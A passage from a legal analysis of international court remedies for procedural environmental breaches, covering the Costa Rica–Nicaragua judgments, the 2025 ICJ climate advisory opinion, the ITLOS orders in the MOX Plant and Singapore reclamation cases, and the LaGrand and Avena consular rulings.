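If other courts take the sentence about material injury literally, the narrower order will be harder to obtain. The Responsibility Articles limit restitution, but they do not require material damage. An order to carry out a missing assessment would resemble the review of convictions that the Court required in LaGrand, where nobody had to show a financial or physical loss. The explanation suggested for Pulp Mills, that talks had already taken place and there was nothing to reopen, does not apply here because the Court never found that Costa Rica had consulted Nicaragua about the road.

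Nicaragua also wanted an expert or a committee to evaluate the extent of the harm and its causes. The Court saw no need, because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. This reasoning is close to circular, since a claimant asks for an expert partly because it has trouble proving harm. The refusal probably made no difference here, but it could decide the outcome of a case where the science is more doubtful.

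Nicaragua also failed to obtain interim measures while the case was pending. In December 2012 it invited the Court to consider them on the Court's own initiative, and the Court declined the following March. Nicaragua made a formal request in October 2013. On 13 December, three weeks after ordering Nicaragua to fill in some of what it had dug, the Court found that the circumstances did not require any measures.

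### The canals

Nicaragua did not deny digging the canals, but it claimed that the first was a natural channel it had only cleared, and that this channel marked the border. The Court found that large, old trees had been growing in the channel's bed until Nicaragua cut them down in 2010, and that by mid-2011 the canal no longer connected the river to the lagoon. It held by fourteen votes to two that the land belonged to Costa Rica.

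Costa Rica had requested interim measures on the day it sued. On 8 March 2011 the Court ordered both countries to keep soldiers, police and civilian staff out of the disputed area and to avoid aggravating the dispute. Nicaragua broke this order in 2013 by digging two more canals and setting up a military camp there. Costa Rica went back to the Court, which on 22 November 2013 ordered Nicaragua to stop all dredging in the area, remove its personnel and fill in a trench on the beach. Costa Rica did not allege any later breach of these specific instructions.

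These orders gave Costa Rica much of what Nicaragua never obtained for the road, because they stopped the activity before judgment and required some physical repair. The Court could make them more easily because Costa Rica was defending territory and the presence of rival forces made the matter urgent. The orders also suited the right in dispute. If the land was Costa Rica's, Nicaragua had no business digging there, so ordering it to leave protected the right that Costa Rica claimed. Nicaragua's claim about the road was different, because a right to have a neighbour assess a road does not include a right to have no road.

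In its final judgment, the Court found unanimously that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty and had disobeyed the 2011 order. Nicaragua had admitted disobeying it and argued that a formal finding would be redundant. The Court replied that Nicaragua remained responsible for the breach even if the breach had ended.

For the non-material injury, though, Costa Rica received a declaration, as Nicaragua did for the road. The declaration covered the incursion, the disobeyed order and two incidents in which Nicaraguan officials had interfered with Costa Ricans using the river. The Court refused guarantees of non-repetition because Nicaragua had complied with the second order and the judgment had settled who owned the land. It also refused, by twelve votes to four, to make Nicaragua pay the legal costs of obtaining that second order.

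The Court usually responds to injuries that cannot be measured in money with a bare declaration, even when soldiers are involved, so this remedy is not special to procedural breaches. Owada, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Owada*, thought it too mild. He would have declared the incursion an unlawful use of force, and considered that such an act generally calls for more than restoring the earlier situation.

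The declaration about the wetland probably helped Costa Rica more than the declaration about the road helped Nicaragua. The first settled who owned the wetland, from which Nicaragua had already withdrawn, while the second settled what Costa Rica should have done in 2010, when the route was still being planned.

### The compensation award of 2018

Costa Rica had also suffered material damage, and the Court held unanimously that Nicaragua must pay for it. The two governments had a year to agree on a sum. They did not agree, and the Court fixed the amount on 2 February 2018:

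| Item | Amount (US$) |
|---|---|
| Loss of environmental goods and services, such as timber and clean air | 120,000.00 |
| Restoration of the wetland | 2,708.39 |
| Costa Rica's expenses resulting from the unlawful activities | 236,032.16 |
| Interest on those expenses | 20,150.04 |
| **Total** | **378,890.59** |

Costa Rica had to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the unlawful activities and each loss. It recovered the cost of monitoring the area and of building a dyke across one of the canals dug in 2013, but not the ordinary salaries it would have paid officials anyway. The Court accepted that a state can claim compensation for environmental damage itself, and need not prove its exact extent if the evidence supports a reasonable estimate. Nicaragua paid the full amount in March 2018.

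The sum is small for a government and far less than Costa Rica had claimed, but the award shows how much easier it is to win compensation when the activity itself is unlawful. Costa Rica only had to connect each loss to digging that Nicaragua had no right to do, without showing that the canals had caused significant harm. It could therefore recover even $2,708.39 for restoration.

Nicaragua faced a higher threshold because the road was on Costa Rican land, and Costa Rica was free to build it as long as it took due care to prevent significant harm across the border. Nicaragua had to bear any lesser effects, even measurable ones. If a treaty had forbidden any road within 100 metres of the river, Nicaragua could have tried to recover the cost of removing sediment that came from stretches of road that close, even if that cost was less than 2 per cent of its dredging bill. It would still have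 needed better evidence, since it never showed that the road had increased the bill at all.

The two claims therefore differ in whether the broken rule made the activity itself unlawful. Nicaragua's digging was unlawful because it was on Costa Rica's territory. Costa Rica acted unlawfully by failing to do the required assessment, but the road itself was lawful, and the Court awarded nothing for the road's effects.

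### The dredging and the problem of hindsight

Costa Rica also made a procedural complaint, arguing that Nicaragua should have assessed how dredging the San Juan might affect Costa Rica, and should have notified and consulted it. The International Court of Justice found that the dredging programme planned in 2006 carried no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica's wetland or to the Colorado River, a branch that runs through Costa Rica. Nicaragua therefore had no duty to assess, notify or consult.

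Dugard dissented on this point in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*. Costa Rica had appointed him, but he accepted that it had broken its duty over the road. He thought the Court had applied a stricter test to the road than to the dredging. It asked what a careful government would have seen in 2010 when it assessed the road, but for the dredging it relied on experts who testified in 2015, after Nicaragua had reduced the programme. He called this reliance on later evidence a "backward looking approach".

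Dugard limited his argument to the wetland. Nicaragua's 2006 study had examined Nicaragua's environment and ignored the Costa Rican wetland. In 2011 a mission under the Ramsar Convention, the treaty that protects important wetlands, had reported that dredging could alter the wetlands of both countries. It recommended studies before the work went ahead. Nicaragua objected that the report was only a draft. One of Nicaragua's two experts had not seen it before Costa Rica's lawyers questioned him about it. Costa Rica's main expert had warned of serious risks if the dredging continued, although he later agreed that the smaller programme was likely to do less damage.

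This criticism is persuasive on the wetland. The Court referred to the programme "planned in 2006", so it seems to have accepted that the date of planning matters. But it gave no separate reasons for its finding on the wetland, and the evidence Dugard describes suggests there was enough risk in 2006 to justify a study. The Court's finding on the Colorado River was better supported, because the 2006 study had found no significant effect on the river's flow and the experts on both sides later agreed.

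If a court judges the original risk by what happened afterwards, a state that skips the assessment and is lucky may avoid even a declaration of breach. The duty to assess risk before acting would then bind only states whose projects cause harm, and those states would usually have broken the harm-prevention rule anyway.

### What the judges' views would change

The judges also disagreed about where the duty to make an assessment comes from. Dugard regarded it as an independent rule, with due diligence as the standard of care for carrying it out. He worried that if the duty were only part of due diligence, a state could argue afterwards that no harm occurred and so no diligence was due. Due diligence is also vague, and a state might claim to have satisfied it in some other way. Owada instead regarded an assessment as one element in a continuous process of preventing harm.

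Donoghue's view was close to Owada's. She doubted that enough states had accepted a specific customary rule on assessments, and preferred to ask in each case whether the state had shown due diligence. But she did not accept the consequence that Dugard feared. In her view, due diligence applies to every phase of a project, from planning to monitoring, and a state that is careless at the planning stage is responsible even if no damage follows. She saw little use in distinguishing procedural from substantive duties, because a later failure of diligence that causes significant harm breaches the same duty, though the state's reparation must then also cover the damage.

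Neither judge proposed a different remedy for the road. Donoghue voted for the paragraph of the judgment that rejected Nicaragua's remaining claims. Dugard voted against it, but the paragraph also rejected Costa Rica's claim about the dredging, which is the part his opinion criticises. The effect of their views on other cases has to be inferred from their reasoning.

Dugard's view would produce more findings of breach. Nicaragua would have been in breach over the dredging, and the Court would have had to consider a remedy it did not need to address. Costa Rica had asked it to stop the dredging until Nicaragua met certain conditions, which its first written argument listed as an adequate assessment, at least three months' notice of any further dredging plans, and proper consideration of Costa Rica's comments. This standstill request was much more modest than Argentina's request to dismantle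 a mill. The Court rejected it because it had found no breach. Even on Dugard's view, the Court might have refused the order for the same reasons it gave about the road, since Costa Rica had not proved harm either. But it would have had to explain why a state that had skipped an assessment could continue dredging without one.

Donoghue's view would help a claimant more when damage appears later. Under the majority's approach, a missing assessment is one breach and significant harm is evidence of another, which the claimant has to prove separately. If both belong to a single duty of care, carelessness at the planning stage is already part of the case when the harm occurs. Her view also weakens one step in the Pulp Mills argument against restitution, which was that the state had broken no substantive duty. On her view, a state that never studied a serious risk would have failed in the main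 duty to prevent harm. The claimant would still have to show that this failure had caused something that restitution could put right.

Donoghue's approach could also help a claimant whose neighbour is still building. If due diligence applies at every phase, a state that continues a risky project without ever having assessed it is still breaching that duty, and the claimant can ask for cessation. The natural order would be to stop the remaining work until the state has assessed it. Donoghue did not make this argument, and she accepted the Court's refusal of cessation for the road. The drawback of her approach is uncertainty at the start, since a state could argue that some cheaper precaution was diligent enough in its circumstances. She thought that such a state "would be hard pressed to explain" going ahead without an assessment, but a claimant would still prefer a fixed rule.

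## The 2025 climate opinion and the link between procedure and harm prevention

Judge Donoghue argued in a separate opinion in 2015 that a careless state can breach the duty to prevent harm even if no harm follows. The whole International Court of Justice moved towards her view in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, which described assessment, notification and consultation as parts of the duty to prevent significant harm. But the Court also repeated that states answer for their procedural duties separately, so lawyers disagree about whether it has given up the separation between procedure and prevention that left Argentina and Nicaragua with only declarations of breach.

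### The question left open in 2015

Brunnée set out the problem in 2016. She had always assumed that a careless state can break the harm-prevention rule even if no harm follows, because the rule requires states to try to prevent harm.

The 2015 judgment made her doubt that the Court agreed, because the Court seemed to have divided the rule in two. It treated the diligent steps a state had to take to prevent significant harm as separate procedural duties. A state also had to take diligent steps not to cause significant harm, but it could not breach that duty through carelessness alone. Suppose two states each build a dam above a neighbour's town without studying the risk, and one dam bursts. On this approach, only the state whose dam burst has broken the harm-prevention rule, although both were equally careless.

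That result has some support in the general law, though it looks arbitrary. Under Article 14 of the Responsibility Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. The commentary gives the pollution in Trail Smelter as an example. The Court relied on the same article in 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. It held that the duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as a state learns of a serious risk, but that a state breaches the duty only if genocide is actually committed. If the harm-prevention rule works the same way, a state that skips its assessment has broken a procedural duty but not yet the rule itself.

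### What the Court said about prevention

The UN General Assembly asked for the opinion in March 2023, after a campaign started by law students in the South Pacific and led by Vanuatu. It asked what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences states face if they have caused significant harm to the climate. The text is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

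The Court held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate system, and that it arises when there is a risk of significant harm, even if "no harm has yet been caused". States exercise due diligence through both the duty's substantive elements, such as taking appropriate measures, and its procedural elements, such as notifying and consulting. The Court also described the duty to assess industrial projects near a border as one instance of a more general rule that states must assess risks to the environment.

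The Court was cautious about notification and consultation. It said due diligence "sometimes" requires them, where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the states need to talk to work out how to prevent it. The Court did not say here that an assessment must first confirm the risk. In 2015, it had declined to decide whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because there was no assessment. A claimant in Nicaragua's position could use the new wording to argue against that result, though not conclusively, since the Court cited the 2015 judgment as its authority and may not have meant to change anything.

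The Court then found that a state's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate may be an internationally wrongful act. Licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels can be such a failure. The wrongful act is the state's failure to regulate, not the emissions themselves. Responsibility does not depend on damage, which matters only when a state claims reparation.

### Did the Court correct its earlier cases?

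In *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), on Völkerrechtsblog, Brunnée argues that a breach of the harm-prevention rule never required actual harm, and that the Court has now said so explicitly. In her view, the Court seems intent on overcoming its old approach, which she calls conceptually unconvincing. A state could therefore breach the rule by failing to assess a risk. She points out that this follows from what the Court had said about assessments and due diligence in *Pulp Mills*.

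The opinion supports her less clearly than she suggests. She combines the Court's statement that a failure to act may be wrongful with its later statement that responsibility arises "whether the act causes harm or not". But the later statement only repeats the general rule in the Responsibility Articles that whether a breach requires harm depends on the particular duty. The Court also said that the duty arises from a risk, but this does not settle whether a breach requires harm, because the Court had held in 2007 that a duty to prevent can arise well before a state can breach it.

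Brunnée could rely more safely on a passage about legal consequences, where the Court gave a state's failure to regulate emissions under its duty of due diligence and its failure to conduct impact assessments as examples of breaches of customary law. The Court did not say that either failure must cause harm to count as a breach. But it had earlier described the wrongful act as "actions or omissions causing significant harm to the climate system". The General Assembly had asked only about states that had caused such harm, and the Court found that emissions were already causing it, so the Court did not have to decide the case of a careless state that causes its neighbour no harm.

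Advitiya Pathak reads the opinion more narrowly in *Beyond Bilateral Notification and Consultation* (2026), on Völkerrechtsblog. She argues that the two kinds of breach merge only where the state's conduct also amounts to a failure to take appropriate action. A government that licenses new oil exploration in those circumstances, without consulting other states, has not used all the means at its disposal to prevent harm, and its failure to consult is part of that substantive failure. Otherwise, the two kinds of breach remain separate, as in Pulp Mills. The opinion's wording firmly supports this reading, since the Court called the procedural obligations "distinct" from the obligation to take substantive measures and quoted the passage in Pulp Mills about answering for them separately.

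Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, takes a position between these two. He thinks courts could judge a state's diligence from a set of indications, including breaches of specific duties such as the duty to require an impact assessment. Repeated failures would create a rebuttable presumption that the state is not acting diligently. He compares this with the European Court of Human Rights' 2024 judgment against Switzerland, in which the court found that several critical gaps in the country's climate policy together showed a breach.

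The three readings would treat the road in the 2015 case differently. For Brunnée, Costa Rica's failure to assess a risky road could itself breach the harm-prevention rule. For Mayer, the failure would count against Costa Rica, which could respond with evidence of other precautions. For Pathak, it would remain a separate procedural breach unless Nicaragua proved a wider failure to act. Under Mayer's approach, Uruguay would be in a weaker position than Costa Rica because it had bypassed the procedure for two mills.

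Brunnée probably gives the best account of where the Court is heading. Her account fits the purpose of the rule and avoids treating two equally careless states differently because one was lucky enough to cause no harm. But the Court did not say it was departing from its earlier judgments, and a government defending itself in a future case could also quote the opinion in its favor.

### Remedies that do not require damage

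The opinion may matter more for remedies than for the classification of breaches. The Court said the duties of cessation and non-repetition "apply irrespective of the existence of harm". In 2015 it had refused to order cessation because the missing assessment was not adversely affecting Nicaragua's rights at the time. Reconciling the two positions by distinguishing harm from an effect on rights would be difficult, because the rights of a state entitled to an assessment are presumably affected for as long as it does not get one.

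Cessation can also require more than the earlier cases suggested. According to the Court, a state may have to revoke the administrative and legislative measures that constitute its wrongful act. A claimant could argue that a permit issued without an assessment is such a measure. The government would reply that its wrongful act was failing to do the assessment, and that the permit itself is lawful. Pulp Mills supports that reply, and the Court does not address it in the opinion. But the claimant has a better answer if the missing assessment breaches the harm-prevention rule, because authorising a risky activity without studying it is then part of the failure to prevent harm.

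The Court also gave an example of an order to perform a duty. Under the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, each party must prepare and communicate a national plan for cutting its emissions. The Court called this duty procedural but also held that the plan's content must meet certain standards. If a state submits an inadequate plan, a competent court could order it to adopt one that complies. Lowland might seek a similar order to reopen the permit.

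The example is most useful while a state is still planning or building a project, because a state can replace an inadequate climate plan at any time, but once a project is finished, it is too late to assess it in advance.

### Claims by states that have suffered no injury

The Court held that the duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, including the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, are owed to all states (obligations *erga omnes*). Any state may complain of a breach, even if it has suffered no injury. If a duty arises only under a climate treaty, any party to that treaty may do so.

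A state without an injury can't claim reparation for itself. It may ask for three things:

- cessation of the wrongful act
- assurances and guarantees of non-repetition
- reparation for the injured state, or for those whom the duty is meant to protect

The Court expressly said that non-injured states may claim reparation on behalf of others, which some commentators have overlooked. Pathak, for instance, writes that the Court confined these states to cessation and non-repetition.

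For a purely procedural breach, this makes a distant state almost as well placed as the neighbour. A neighbour that can't prove damage can obtain cessation, a declaration and perhaps a guarantee of non-repetition. The distant state can ask for cessation and a guarantee, and the court will normally find a breach in deciding that claim. The distant state's ability to sue also matters politically, since a small neighbour may not want to sue a powerful state on which it depends.

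It is less clear how far this right extends beyond the climate. Brunnée infers that all harm-prevention duties, including procedural ones, are owed to every state. The Court relied on a narrower reason, the common interest of all states in "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". A river shared by two countries is not such a commons, so Norway probably could not sue Uruguay for failing to consult Argentina about theirs.

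A few weeks later, the Institute of International Law, a private association of international lawyers, addressed the commons in its resolution *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). The resolution covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Under it, states must assess risky activities before permitting them and must notify all other states of a risk. The duty to notify applies whether the state learns of the risk through an assessment or in some other way, so a state could not avoid giving notice by declining to study a danger it already knew about.

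All these duties are owed to every state, and any state may invoke a breach. The resolution therefore confirms that, in these areas, a state that has suffered no harm can base a claim on a missing assessment or notice alone. The resolution does not bind states, and it does not specify what compensation, if any, would follow. It is also not independent support for Brunnée's reading of the Court, because she was one of the two rapporteurs who prepared it.

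Standing also does not give a court jurisdiction. Niklas Reetz, in a chapter of Tigre, Bönnemann and De Spiegeleir's *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025), calls jurisdiction "the elephant in the room" and notes that several high-emitting states, including Australia, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom, have made general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. A claimant would have to rely on other means, such as lawful countermeasures, against any state that has not consented in some form.

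### Why compensation still depends on causation

For compensation, the Court kept the test it had applied to Costa Rica's claim in 2018, which requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the loss. It called the test flexible and left its application to individual cases. It rejected both some governments' argument that nobody could establish such a link for climate change and others' argument that the Court should presume one.

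The Court's formal answer requires a causal link for full reparation in any form. Elsewhere the Court said that reparation implies damage, which the claimant must demonstrate. Read literally, that statement would rule out even the declarations of 2010 and 2015, which the Court granted as satisfaction, a form of reparation. The Court probably had material losses in mind, since it confirmed in the same opinion that a declaration can serve as satisfaction.

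The 2007 Genocide judgment shows how demanding the causal test can be. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. The Court found that Serbia had influence over those forces, knew of the serious risk and did nothing to prevent the killings. Serbia had therefore breached its duty to try to prevent the genocide, and Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia could have stopped it.

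To get compensation, however, Bosnia had to show with sufficient certainty that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty. The Court was not satisfied of this, so it held that the appropriate remedy for the failure to prevent was a declaration, not compensation. It did so even though Serbia had broken one of the most important substantive duties in international law and the damage was beyond dispute. Reclassifying a skipped assessment as a substantive breach would therefore not by itself entitle anyone to money.

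The Court was more flexible in 2022, when it decided how much Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its part in the war there between 1998 and 2003. It held that the required link may vary with the rule the state broke and with the nature and extent of the injury. A state does not escape having to make reparation merely because its conduct was one of several causes. In some situations one state may have to repair all the damage, and in others the Court may divide responsibility among those who caused it.

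The Court went furthest for Ituri, a district that Uganda had occupied. As the occupying power, Uganda had to be vigilant in preventing abuses there, including abuses by rebel groups. The Court put the burden on Uganda to show that a particular injury there had not resulted from its failure to meet its obligations. The total award was US$325 million. The Court set global sums for broad categories of damage because war had destroyed much of the evidence needed for an exact calculation.

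Suppose that Upland had skipped its assessment as well as its notice, and that in the factory's third year a leak poisoned the river. On the 2007 approach, Lowland would have to prove that an assessment would have revealed the danger, that Upland would then have changed its plans, and that the change would have prevented the leak. The second point would be the hardest to prove, since Upland was free to go ahead after consultation. If the Court treated Upland like Uganda in Ituri, Upland would have to prove that the leak would have happened anyway.

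There is a reasonable case for shifting the burden in this way, because the missing assessment would have shown what Upland could have foreseen, and Upland is responsible for its absence. But Uganda had powers and duties as an occupier that a state does not acquire merely by licensing a factory, and in 2025 the Court cited the 2022 judgment to support the view that causation can't be presumed. The Court did not mention the 2007 ruling on compensation when it discussed causation, so it is uncertain which approach it would take to a missing assessment.

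The global sums that the Court awarded in 2022 also do little for a claimant who cannot prove harm. In the climate opinion, the Court accepted that it may exceptionally award such a sum where the exact extent of the damage is uncertain. The claimant still has to show that there was a loss and that the breach caused it, so the Court would have no loss to estimate if the river below Upland's factory stayed clean.

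### The weight of the opinion

As Jackson notes in *ICJ climate change opinion*, an advisory opinion is non-binding. It does not require any state to pay or do anything, whereas the judgments of 2010 and 2015 formally bound the countries involved in them, though no others. The Court can also reason differently in a new case. The judges adopted the climate opinion's formal conclusions unanimously, so other courts will probably give it considerable weight.

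If Nicaragua brought the road case today, it could argue that Costa Rica's failure to make an assessment breached the harm-prevention rule as well as a procedural duty. It could ask the Court to stop further construction until Costa Rica had made an assessment, and cite the opinion to show that cessation does not require harm. It would have a better chance of a ruling on the missing notice. But on the same evidence about sediment, it would still get no compensation, because it could not identify a loss the road had caused.

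## International courts that ordered the missing procedure to be carried out

Lowland's most realistic hope was an order that Upland reopen the factory's permit, consult and decide again. Argentina and Nicaragua got no such order, but other claimants have. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which hears disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, has twice issued interim measures requiring states to cooperate over a project already under way. The International Court of Justice has gone further in final judgments, in cases where a state had convicted prisoners without telling them they could ask their consulate for help.

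### A nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea

On 3 October 2001 the United Kingdom authorised a plant at Sellafield, on the English coast facing Ireland, to make mixed oxide (MOX) reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. The MOX plant would discharge small quantities of radioactive waste. Ireland began an arbitration three weeks later, complaining that the United Kingdom had withheld information and relied on an inadequate environmental statement from 1993. Among other things, Ireland asked the arbitrators to keep the plant closed until the United Kingdom had properly assessed its environmental impact.

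The plant was due to start up around 20 December, before the arbitrators were appointed, so Ireland asked ITLOS to suspend the authorisation in the meantime. It argued that starting the plant was close to irreversible, because stopping the plutonium feed would not be enough to undo it. The United Kingdom answered that any risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small" and that it could still decommission the plant if it lost the case, though this would be difficult and expensive.

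In *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), ITLOS declined to order any suspension because it saw no urgency in the short period before the arbitrators took over, which it expected in early February 2002 (*Order in the MOX Plant Case*, 2001). It also recorded a British promise that the plant would not lead to extra shipments of radioactive material in that period. But it unanimously ordered the British and Irish governments to start consultations at once, exchange more information about the plant's possible effects on the Irish Sea, monitor those effects, and devise measures against pollution where appropriate. It based the order on the duty to cooperate, which it called a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution.

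Ireland obtained this order without showing that the plant was likely to harm the sea. *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves* infers that the Tribunal found no urgent need to protect Ireland's right to be free from pollution, but implicitly found an urgent need to protect its rights to cooperation and information. In 2006, however, the International Court of Justice refused Argentina's requests to order Uruguay to cooperate and to halt the mill.

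The judges voted unanimously but did not fully agree. Székely (2001), whom Ireland had appointed, explained in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Székely* that he would have granted Ireland's request and that he voted for the order only so that the weaker measure could pass. Anderson (2001), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Anderson*, thought the operative part went too far.

Mensah (2001), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Mensah*, declined to suspend the plant to protect Ireland's procedural rights. He thought a missing consultation or assessment was reversible, because the arbitrators could later order the United Kingdom to decommission the plant or "to go back to the drawing board" and complete the procedure. This is the clearest statement by any of these judges that a court has the power to make the order Lowland wants. It is also a risky reason for refusing a suspension, since it depends on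 a later court being willing to use that power, and *Pulp Mills* suggests that a claimant shouldn't count on that.

The arbitrators, with Mensah presiding, reviewed the results in June 2003. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case* (2003), they were satisfied that the two governments had cooperated more since the order, but were concerned that the cooperation had sometimes been less timely or effective than it could have been. One problem was that the governments had no secure arrangements for coordinating the many agencies involved, and the arbitrators recommended that they set some up.

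The arbitrators refused to go beyond this. Ireland wanted a limit on discharges from the MOX plant, but its Attorney General had accepted that they were "not of a significant magnitude". Ireland also wanted the United Kingdom to take no step that might undermine an assessment the arbitrators could order later. The arbitrators replied that the assessment belonged to the main case, and that the request did not make clear what the United Kingdom had to do in the meantime. Ireland therefore never obtained an order for the step it most wanted.

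Ireland did gain information and access. In January 2005, a minister told the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, that both governments had still been reporting to the arbitrators in November 2004. The Government of Ireland's *Irish Treaty Series* (2004) contains an agreement with the United Kingdom, dated 10 December 2004, on early notification of nuclear accidents and exchange of information about nuclear facilities. Ireland's radiation protection institute and police were also allowed into Sellafield. In the Oireachtas (2005), a minister called that access "a substantial advance" on the position before the talks under the Convention. He had an obvious reason to present the talks as a success, but access to the site is a concrete improvement on exchanging letters.

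The case ended without a decision on whether the United Kingdom had breached any obligation. In May 2006 the European Court of Justice found that Ireland had broken European law by suing under the Convention, and the government discussed the ruling in the Oireachtas (2006). Ireland withdrew its claim in February 2007 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The MOX Plant Case*, 2008). The plant closed for commercial reasons. It lost its Japanese customers after the Fukushima accident, having made 15 tonnes of fuel at a total cost of £1.4 billion, according to Scientific American's *Plutonium Fuel Supplier Shuts Down in Wake of Fukushima Disaster*.

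### Singapore's new shoreline

The second ITLOS order had more effect on the project. Singapore was reclaiming land from the Straits of Johor, the narrow waters between it and Malaysia, at Tuas in the west and around the island of Pulau Tekong in the east. Malaysia complained that Singapore had gone ahead without consulting it or properly assessing the effects on Malaysian waters. Malaysia began arbitration on 4 July 2003 and asked ITLOS in September to stop the works.

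In its *Order in the Case Concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2003), ITLOS let Singapore's reclamation works continue. But it found that Malaysia and Singapore had not cooperated enough before the arbitration began, and that it could not exclude harm to the marine environment. It ordered the two countries to set up a group of independent experts to study the works' effects within a year and propose ways to deal with any harm. The experts also had to report early on Area D, a section off Pulau Tekong that Singapore was still filling in. *Land Reclamation dispute between Malaysia and Singapore* (2003) reproduces the text of the order.

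ITLOS also ordered Singapore not to reclaim land in ways that might cause irreparable prejudice to Malaysia's rights or serious harm to the marine environment, taking particular account of the experts' reports. On its own, this limit would have been too vague to restrain much. Singapore was supposed to learn from the study which methods or designs came close to breaching it.

The experts, two chosen by each government, finished their study in November 2004. Tommy Koh, who had represented Singapore in the case, later reported that it identified 57 possible effects. Forty showed up in a computer model but would probably have been undetectable in the water. The other 17 were detectable, but Singapore could remove them or make them insignificant with countermeasures. Malaysia had therefore not faced the disaster it feared, though it was right that the design needed some changes.

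The governments reached a settlement on 26 April 2005, based on the experts' recommendations. Singapore agreed to alter the final shoreline of Area D and to pay 374,400 ringgit, a little under US$100,000 at the time, for Malaysian fishermen's losses. Malaysia dropped its case.

It is hard to say how much of this Malaysia owed to the order. The Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal* claims that Singapore had already agreed to a joint study after a meeting in August, before the case went to ITLOS, and had been offering information and talks since July. That may well be true, but Malaysia had protested for more than a year before then with little success, so the threat of litigation probably prompted the offers. The order turned them into binding duties with a deadline. Without it, Singapore could have withdrawn or weakened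 them after the hearing.

It also helped that Singapore had promised not to take any irreversible step in building the stone edge of Area D until the study was complete, so there was still time to build the different shoreline the experts proposed. The fixes were cheap, too. If the experts had concluded that Singapore should abandon Area D, the order would not have required it to agree, although continuing might then have breached the limit on harmful works.

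### Review and reconsideration

ITLOS made both orders before anyone had found a breach. A claimant like Lowland needs a remedy that still works once its neighbour's breach is proven and the factory is open. The International Court of Justice developed one for breaches of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. Under Article 36, the authorities must tell an arrested foreigner without delay that he can contact his consulate.

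Arizona sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for murder without telling them of their right to have the German consulate notified. It executed both in 1999, even though the International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to try to prevent Walter's execution. In the LaGrand judgment of 2001, the Court held that the failure to inform the brothers was itself a breach, and that Germany did not have to show that it would have helped them or that its help would have changed the verdict. If the same breach occurred in a future case that ended in prolonged detention or a severe penalty, the Court held, an apology would not be enough, and the United States would have to allow "review and reconsideration" of the conviction and sentence.

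Mexico asked for more than this in *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals* (2004). The International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached its duties towards 51 Mexicans, all of them on death row when the case began. Mexico wanted the Court to have their convictions and sentences annulled, to restore the position before the breach. The Court refused because it considered only the earlier breaches, and not the convictions themselves, contrary to international law.

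That reasoning closely resembles the argument that saved Uruguay's mill, where the procedure was unlawful but the result was not. In *Avena*, though, the Court did not stop at a declaration. It ordered the United States to provide review and reconsideration in each case, by means of its own choosing, so that American courts would examine whether the breach had caused "actual prejudice" to the defendant. The Court attached some conditions:

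- Courts had to carry out the review. A governor's power to grant clemency was not enough by itself, though it could supplement the court's work.
- The courts had to give full weight to the treaty breach, and could not refuse to consider it because the defendant had failed to raise it in time. Many of the prisoners had missed that deadline because nobody had told them of the right.
- The outcome stayed open. A court could conclude that the breach had made no difference and leave the sentence in place.

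This remedy suits a procedural breach because it leaves the question of whether the breach mattered to a court that has the trial record and can hear witnesses. A consulate might have found a Mexican defendant a better lawyer, brought evidence of his childhood from Mexico, or advised him not to confess before he had legal advice. It might also have done nothing useful. Mexico could hardly have proved in The Hague what would have happened in 51 trials, but it only had to prove that the authorities had not informed the men of their consular rights.

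The same order would help Lowland, whose claim to restitution failed because it could not prove that consultation would have moved the factory or changed its design. Lowland would not have to prove this to an international court to get the order. Upland's permitting authority would have to consider moving or redesigning the factory in light of Lowland's evidence.

The drawback is that the state that broke the rule also conducts the review. An official asked to reconsider a factory that is already operating, or a judge asked to reopen a murder conviction after ten years, has strong reasons to find that following the rule would have changed nothing. The Court's conditions reduce this risk but do not remove it.

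### One judgment in Oklahoma and Texas

The Death Penalty Information Center's *World Court Rules That U.S. Violated Rights of Mexican Foreign Nationals* (2004) reports that three of the 51 had exhausted their ordinary appeals. According to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case, *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals*, it was up to the United States to find a suitable form of review for them as well. The first test came within weeks, because Oklahoma planned to execute one of the three, Osbaldo Torres, on 18 May 2004.

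On 13 May, Oklahoma's highest criminal court stayed the execution and ordered a hearing on whether the breach had prejudiced him. Later that day Governor Brad Henry commuted the sentence to life imprisonment without parole, citing the treaty breach and the *Avena* judgment among his reasons. The hearing still took place, and the courts did not overturn the conviction.

Torres's case is the best example of the remedy working, with two reservations. Clemency saved his life, and the International Court of Justice had said that clemency alone was not sufficient. The state's parole board had also recommended clemency. But the Oklahoma court ordered a hearing, as *Avena* required, even though the time for ordinary appeals had passed.

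José Medellín, convicted of taking part in the murder of two teenage girls in Houston, was another of the 51. In February 2005 President George W. Bush instructed state courts to give effect to the judgment. A week later his government withdrew from the protocol under which Mexico had sued. After the withdrawal, no state could use the protocol to bring another such case against the United States, but the duty to review the 51 cases remained.

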